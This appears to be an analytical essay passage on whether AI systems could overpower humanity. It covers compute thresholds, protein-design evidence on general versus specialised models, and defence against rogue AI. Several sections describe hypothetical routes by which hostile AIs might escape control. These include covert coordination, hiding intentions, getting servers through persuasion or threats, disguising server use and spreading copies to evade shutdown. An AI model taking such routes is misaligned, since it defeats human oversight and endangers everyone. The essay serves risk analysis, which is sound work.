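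In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code that generated shapes for small proteins meant to attach to them. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then proposed the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35, or 10.9 percent, attached to their target. More than half of the successes were for a single target, and another target had only one success.

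This supports Drexler's picture of a general model that works with specialists, but the roles were partly reversed, since the general model did the most creative step itself. In further experiments it also wrote sequences. Of 107 proteins with three new shapes, 14 attached to their targets. On a computer benchmark of 30 design problems, 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model.

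Specialised models are still ahead on other tasks. OpenAI concedes that the original RFdiffusion study reported higher laboratory success rates, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates first. OpenAI's models are also clearly weaker at predicting the complete structure of a protein. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. But the same article reports that Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised protein models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins.

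Protein design was one of the best examples of a field dominated by specialised models, but general models took over several parts of it without needing a separate model for each. This is evidence against the expectation that AI will remain a collection of narrow experts. Many specialised models may still exist in the future, but probably alongside general ones.

### Applying the same standard to humanity

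If collections of limited minds always stay limited, then so does human civilisation, the most impressive such collection we know of. Eight billion people could then do little more than a few very able ones, and humanity's total brainpower would offer hardly any protection against AI.

If humanity's total brainpower counts because people specialise and combine their results, then the total for a collection of small expert models should count for the same reason. Anyone who defends the total-brainpower argument by claiming that machine computation doesn't add up in this way has to identify a difference between people and small expert models that explains why.

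The most plausible difference between humanity and a collection of small expert models is that people are generalists who have specialised. A plumber can't say which coating is safe for an implant, but can understand the question, look for a chemist and a doctor, and notice if their answers conflict. A model that only classifies X-rays can do none of this. People also share a lot of common sense, which lets experts in different fields talk to one another. A collection of truly narrow models lacks this, so it could stay limited even though humanity doesn't.

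People can also learn a new field when a problem requires it, while a collection of small models covers only the specialties its developers thought of. Drexler expects AI systems to identify missing specialties and train new models for them within days or even hours. If he's right, machines would lose this disadvantage and might adapt faster than people, who need years to learn a field.

These differences protect us only if nothing in the collection is general. Adding one capable general model supplies most of what was missing, as Biomni illustrates. Even today's small language models aren't very narrow. The five in Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment could all read a problem description, write a program and learn from another model's crash.

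Humanity is also at a disadvantage because people retrain slowly. A person who has spent 20 years becoming a dentist can't become a physicist overnight, but the owner of a data centre full of small expert models can replace them with a general model on the same chips. The limit is in the software, so a large stock of chips remains a reason for concern even while most of them are running models that can do only one thing.

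## How much combined ability an AI would need to overpower humanity

Even if machine effort combined perfectly, we would still need to know how much of it a takeover requires. Premise 4 puts the threshold at the human total. The most explicit attempt to estimate that threshold came in April 2023, in the argument that followed Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*.

### A hundred billion GPUs

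Cannell supposed that even the best AI design would need about ten GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and that a superintelligence able to kill humanity would need the equivalent of 10 billion brains. It would therefore need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's total energy use. As Cannell reads him, Yudkowsky expects nanotechnology to make computing a million times more efficient, which would reduce the requirement to 100 megawatts and the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs. Cannell thinks no such gain is available because biology is already close to the physical limits.

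One commenter replied that nobody would now defend the figure of 10 billion brains, which seemed at least five orders of magnitude too high. The commenter thought ten million simulated people would probably be enough, and that an AI could need far fewer if it avoided the waste of coordinating through a world economy.

Another commenter noted that some supercomputers draw 20 megawatts, enough to run a million brains at 20 watts each, and said that a million brains working together really well could probably out-think humanity. Running a million brain-equivalents on that power would require hardware as efficient as a brain, which nobody has built. At Cannell's figure of 10 kilowatts per brain-equivalent, 20 megawatts would run only 2,000.

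The table applies Cannell's hardware figures to each suggested threshold, counting each GPU as one H100.

| Brain-equivalents needed | GPUs | Power | Compared with the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 100 terawatts | 2,000 times as many |
| 10 million | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Twice as many |
| 1 million | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | A fifth |
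| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | A fiftieth |

Reaching the threshold in the last row, which is five orders of magnitude below Cannell's, would take less hardware than the Colossus 2 data centre already has. But neither Cannell nor the commenter derived their threshold. Cannell's is roughly the world's population, and the commenter's is a judgement about how much of that population's effort is wasted.

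Cannell's hardware figure is also at the pessimistic end. If an AI worker needs only the 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s implied by the estimates for OpenAI, running 10 billion of them would take about nine times the world's current stock of chips, rather than 2,000 times.

The commenter habryka argued that AI running on the output of a single power station would probably be enough to disempower humanity. Cannell answered that a typical station produces about a gigawatt, enough for a million GPUs. A data centre of that size would cost over $100 billion, and Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold to supply it. Even then, he didn't think 100,000 copies of a next-generation model would easily overpower everyone.

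Companies have since built data centres of that size, and humanity is still in charge. This only weakly supports Cannell, because no AI is known to have used a whole data centre to attempt a takeover.

Counting only the power that brains use also understates how much energy people need. One commenter calculated that American brains use 6.6 gigawatts, while the American food system uses about 500. If we include the energy needed to feed people, each brain requires about 1.5 kilowatts, and Cannell's 10 kilowatts is less than seven times as much.

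### What Cannell was arguing against

Several people objected that human groups scale badly, so computing power should scale better. Cannell replied that he was using the brain as a unit of measurement and hadn't assumed that ability grows in proportion. He had fixed two points, one human and a superintelligence equivalent to 10 billion humans, and many curves could connect them.

But if human groups scale badly, the second point should move. In the model of results used earlier, 10 billion people with a scaling exponent of 0.5 achieve as much as 100,000 people whose efforts combine perfectly. Matching them would take about 4.6 million machines of equal quality with an exponent of 0.75, or 100,000 with an exponent of 1. Both numbers happen to be close to the commenter's two figures. The exponents are illustrative, though, and nobody has shown that large groups of AIs combine better than people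 do.

Cannell gave a better reason for a high threshold, which is that humanity includes its computers and its own AI systems. He also explained that he was attacking one particular scenario, which his follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, defines as an AI going from the ability of one person to that of human civilisation within days or hours.

In that scenario, the AI has to invent a much better way of making computers. Cannell thought this would take roughly as much intellectual work as people have put into today's chip factories. He conceded that taking over the world would probably take less. So he doesn't offer his 100-terawatt calculation as the minimum for a takeover, and it can't support premise 4.

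Part of his case against a rapid explosion has also weakened. In 2023 he estimated that all the world's high-end GPUs, fewer than a million, could perform about 10^26 operations a day. If training a human-level AI took 10^26 operations and each further step took ten times as many as the last, an AI that seized every GPU would need more than a week for the next step.

At their top rated speed, the world's chips at the end of 2026 could complete the first step in about three hours and the second in another 28 hours. An AI would still have to seize them all and make them work together across the world. Cannell also argues that every year without an intelligence explosion increases the ability an AI would need, because the civilisation it would have to beat keeps getting more capable.

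### Inventing a weapon, winning a war or buying influence

If an AI could overpower humanity by inventing one decisive technology, the threshold would be the work needed to invent it, and the number of people alive would hardly matter. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years even with John von Neumann's help.

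Suppose the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about seven million AI workers on tasks that AI could already do. They could supply 300,000 person-years of work in 16 days. A real project would take much longer, because most people on the Manhattan Project built and ran plants, and some steps have to wait for others. Still, the Manhattan Project used a tiny fraction of humanity's brainpower.

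In a war, the ability an AI would need depends on its opponent. Better planning helps only if the other side can't match it, and weapons, factories and territory matter too. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by force or through influence.

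Fifty million AIs would equal about 0.6 percent of humanity by number, or 6 percent if we multiply by their speed. Amodei therefore rejects premise 4, though he asserts the conclusion more than he derives it. He considers the AIs' lack of bodies the best counterargument. He answers that they could take over existing robots and self-driving cars or build new ones, and that people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 one company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on only 6 percent of its computing power, supplying about a tenth as much thinking as Amodei's country.

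AIs could also gain power gradually, without having to win a fight, which Cannell finds more likely. He put the chance of doom at 5 to 10 percent, and expects AIs that want power to pursue it covertly while people remain useful as efficient general-purpose robots. If AI causes human extinction, he thinks it will probably be by slowly outcompeting people economically. It is hard to say how much brainpower this would take, because most human thinking earns no money and decides nothing outside the thinker's own life, so AIs could come to make most of the important decisions while humanity still had most of the brainpower.

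To survive without people, AIs would also have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when they could do this. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, partly because robots break down too often and much of what chip engineers know isn't written down.

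Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI would need if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people would be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people. An AI whose only goal was control could leave billions of people at work, but it would have to keep them obedient.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

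Karnofsky thinks AIs could overpower humanity through numbers alone. On Cold Takes, he compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry if that population rivalled the Earth's.

He calculated that about 300 million copies could run for a year, more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. If the training run took 100 days, as *Counting AGIs* assumes, the machines used for it could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. The copies could also research how to run more copies per machine.

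Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well at first, because people would be increasing their numbers anyway. They would still need a place where people couldn't switch them off. They might get people to rent property and servers for them through persuasion, payment or threats. They might also break into a company's systems and make its servers appear to be doing ordinary work. From a safe base they could develop weapons, build robots with hidden controls and recruit more allies.

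Restricting AI to a few copies wouldn't necessarily prevent this. It would leave a lot of computing power that wasn't running advanced AI, and a single escaped copy could gain access to that power by hacking or renting computers.

The number of copies is very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each one takes a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in the report he draws on. Using the central estimate while leaving the training compute unchanged would reduce 300 million copies to 30 million. The choice of method matters even more. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is seven million workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million, but dividing the same hardware's computing power by the FLOP/s of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

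Karnofsky's assumption about training looks more reasonable. *Counting AGIs* projects that the largest feasible training run will reach 10^30 operations in about 2034, two years earlier than in his example. Even if a developer spent its whole budget on training, investors would probably pay for the computing needed to run the copies once it was clear that the model could do most jobs.

The number of copies may not be the main obstacle. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running soon after its release. An AI that became clever enough to take over with a million copies would probably soon have that many.

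Karnofsky's most important assumption is that AIs with human-like skills would, for some reason, consistently work together to overthrow humanity. This is a reasonable way to isolate the question of whether they would win, but it assumes a level of coordination that no human group of hundreds of millions has ever had. If the AIs' goals differed even slightly, they might come into conflict over what to do with the world. AIs made by similar methods may have more in common with one another than with people, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to keep so many of them allied.

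### One human among the chimpanzees

On the opposing side, Ngo observes that no single human was clever enough to take the world from the chimpanzees. The first AI slightly cleverer than a person might also be unable to take it from us, especially since we already have language and technology.

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Alice could spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes from living in a society that has saved up millions of other people's discoveries. If he were twice as clever, his technology wouldn't be twice as good, though he could probably buy somewhat more of what everyone else has.

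Grace infers that an AI somewhat better than a person should achieve somewhat more than a person, which is far less than a society achieves. But she acknowledges that AIs can read most of what humanity has written and will probably coordinate better than people. Her argument is therefore strong when applied to a single AI of roughly human ability, but much weaker when applied to millions of copies. It gives some support to premise 4, since it implies that an AI would need to operate on the scale of a society to overpower humanity, though that society could be smaller than ours.

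Grace also mentions an exception in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten. The first AI to solve a ten would surpass all of humanity at that task, even if it were only slightly better than the best person. AI systems did something like this in mathematics this autumn. If a takeover depended on a problem of that kind, such as finding a flaw that no security expert could find, the size of the human population would offer little protection.

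Grace also doubts that intelligence is the main source of power. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Elephants don't rule gnats, though they are smarter. These comparisons are less reassuring than they look, because laws stop clever people from taking what they want, and very few of them are trying to take over. Elephants don't compete with gnats for much, but they compete with people for land and have lost a great deal of it.

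Her best point is that society limits what an AI is allowed to do. AIs don't usually receive wages, own property or vote, and the profits from their work go to their owners. An AI could do brilliant research for years without gaining any power of its own. Karnofsky's hostile AIs would have to deceive or recruit people to get around these restrictions, which makes a takeover harder. But the restrictions protect us less as companies give AIs more control over money and equipment.

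Grace treats the amount of AI thinking as an open empirical question. AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could, and these cases are about 16 orders of magnitude apart. The share of this thinking that goes towards gaining power also matters, because AIs that spend nearly all their time on the work people give them have little left for that.

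### Defenders with AI of their own

A hostile AI would face people using the best available tools, so its abilities should be compared with what people can do with those tools. Grace points out that an AI artist would be far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator.

She expects the remaining gap to be small in large, slow projects such as scientific research, where the time a person takes to consult a tool hardly matters. AIs that act on their own would have a bigger advantage in situations that change quickly, such as cyberattacks and battles, so defenders might have to let their own AIs act without waiting for approval.

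A simple model shows how much loyal AIs could help. Let H be humanity's ability without AI, A the total ability of all AIs, and f the fraction of that ability belonging to AIs that turn against people. If everything adds up and the larger total wins, the hostile AIs need:

f > 1/2 + H/(2A)

If AIs and people are equally capable in total, hostile AIs can't win even if every AI joins them, because the two sides would be evenly matched. If AIs are twice as capable as people in total, more than three-quarters of them must turn hostile to win, and if they are ten times as capable, more than 55 percent must. The hostile share has to be more than half, however capable AI becomes.

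On this model, one company's rogue AI couldn't overpower humanity today. OpenAI used roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together used about 30 percent. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that the top companies may capture a much larger share within a few years.

The model favors the defenders because it treats all AI ability as interchangeable. A company with a much better AI than anyone else's might have a decisive advantage with a tenth of the chips. The model also assumes that the AIs counted as loyal really are. Copies of one AI have the same training, so if one is willing to betray people, many others may be too. Defenders would be safer with several AIs trained in different ways, although even AIs from different companies often make the same mistakes.

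Hostile AIs also have a coordination problem. An AI that wants to recruit another has to reveal its intentions, and the other might report it. The AIs also have to act at about the same time, because isolated attempts would warn people. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly hold off until they see a chance to succeed together. Many would-be rebels never get that chance, but copies of the same model may be able to predict one another's decisions better than human rebels can.

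### Whether poor coordination weakens the defence

People who combine their efforts badly may still be able to defend themselves, because defence often needs less cooperation than invention. To stop a dangerous AI, people may only need to agree to turn it off, while those designing a new technology have to agree on a long series of choices and understand each other's work.

Large numbers of people help most with noticing the danger. Suppose 1,000 engineers each have a 0.5 percent chance of spotting that an AI is hiding something. If their chances are independent, there is a 99.3 percent chance that at least one will spot it. They don't have to work together, as long as the one who notices can convince somebody with the authority to act. The chance of detection would be much lower if they all relied on the same monitoring software and it missed the problem.

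Shutting down an AI that has already spread is much harder, because one surviving copy might be enough to start again. If an AI has copies at 20 separate sites, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding and closing each one, they have only a 36 percent chance of closing all of them. The outcome then depends on the least effective defender, because one government that protects its own AI, or one company that ignores the warnings, could undo everyone else's work.

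People would also have to agree that there was an emergency. Nearly everyone would be worse off after a takeover, so people would share a strong interest in resisting an obvious one. But Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to keep the scale of the threat unclear, and to make enough allies that governments hesitate to attack. Switching off AI would harm any country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on it, and the harm would be greater if its rivals kept theirs running.

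Poor coordination harms defence least early on, when a company can stop a model on its own servers without anyone else's consent. But the evidence of danger is also likely to be weakest then, and the company has the most to lose by acting on it.
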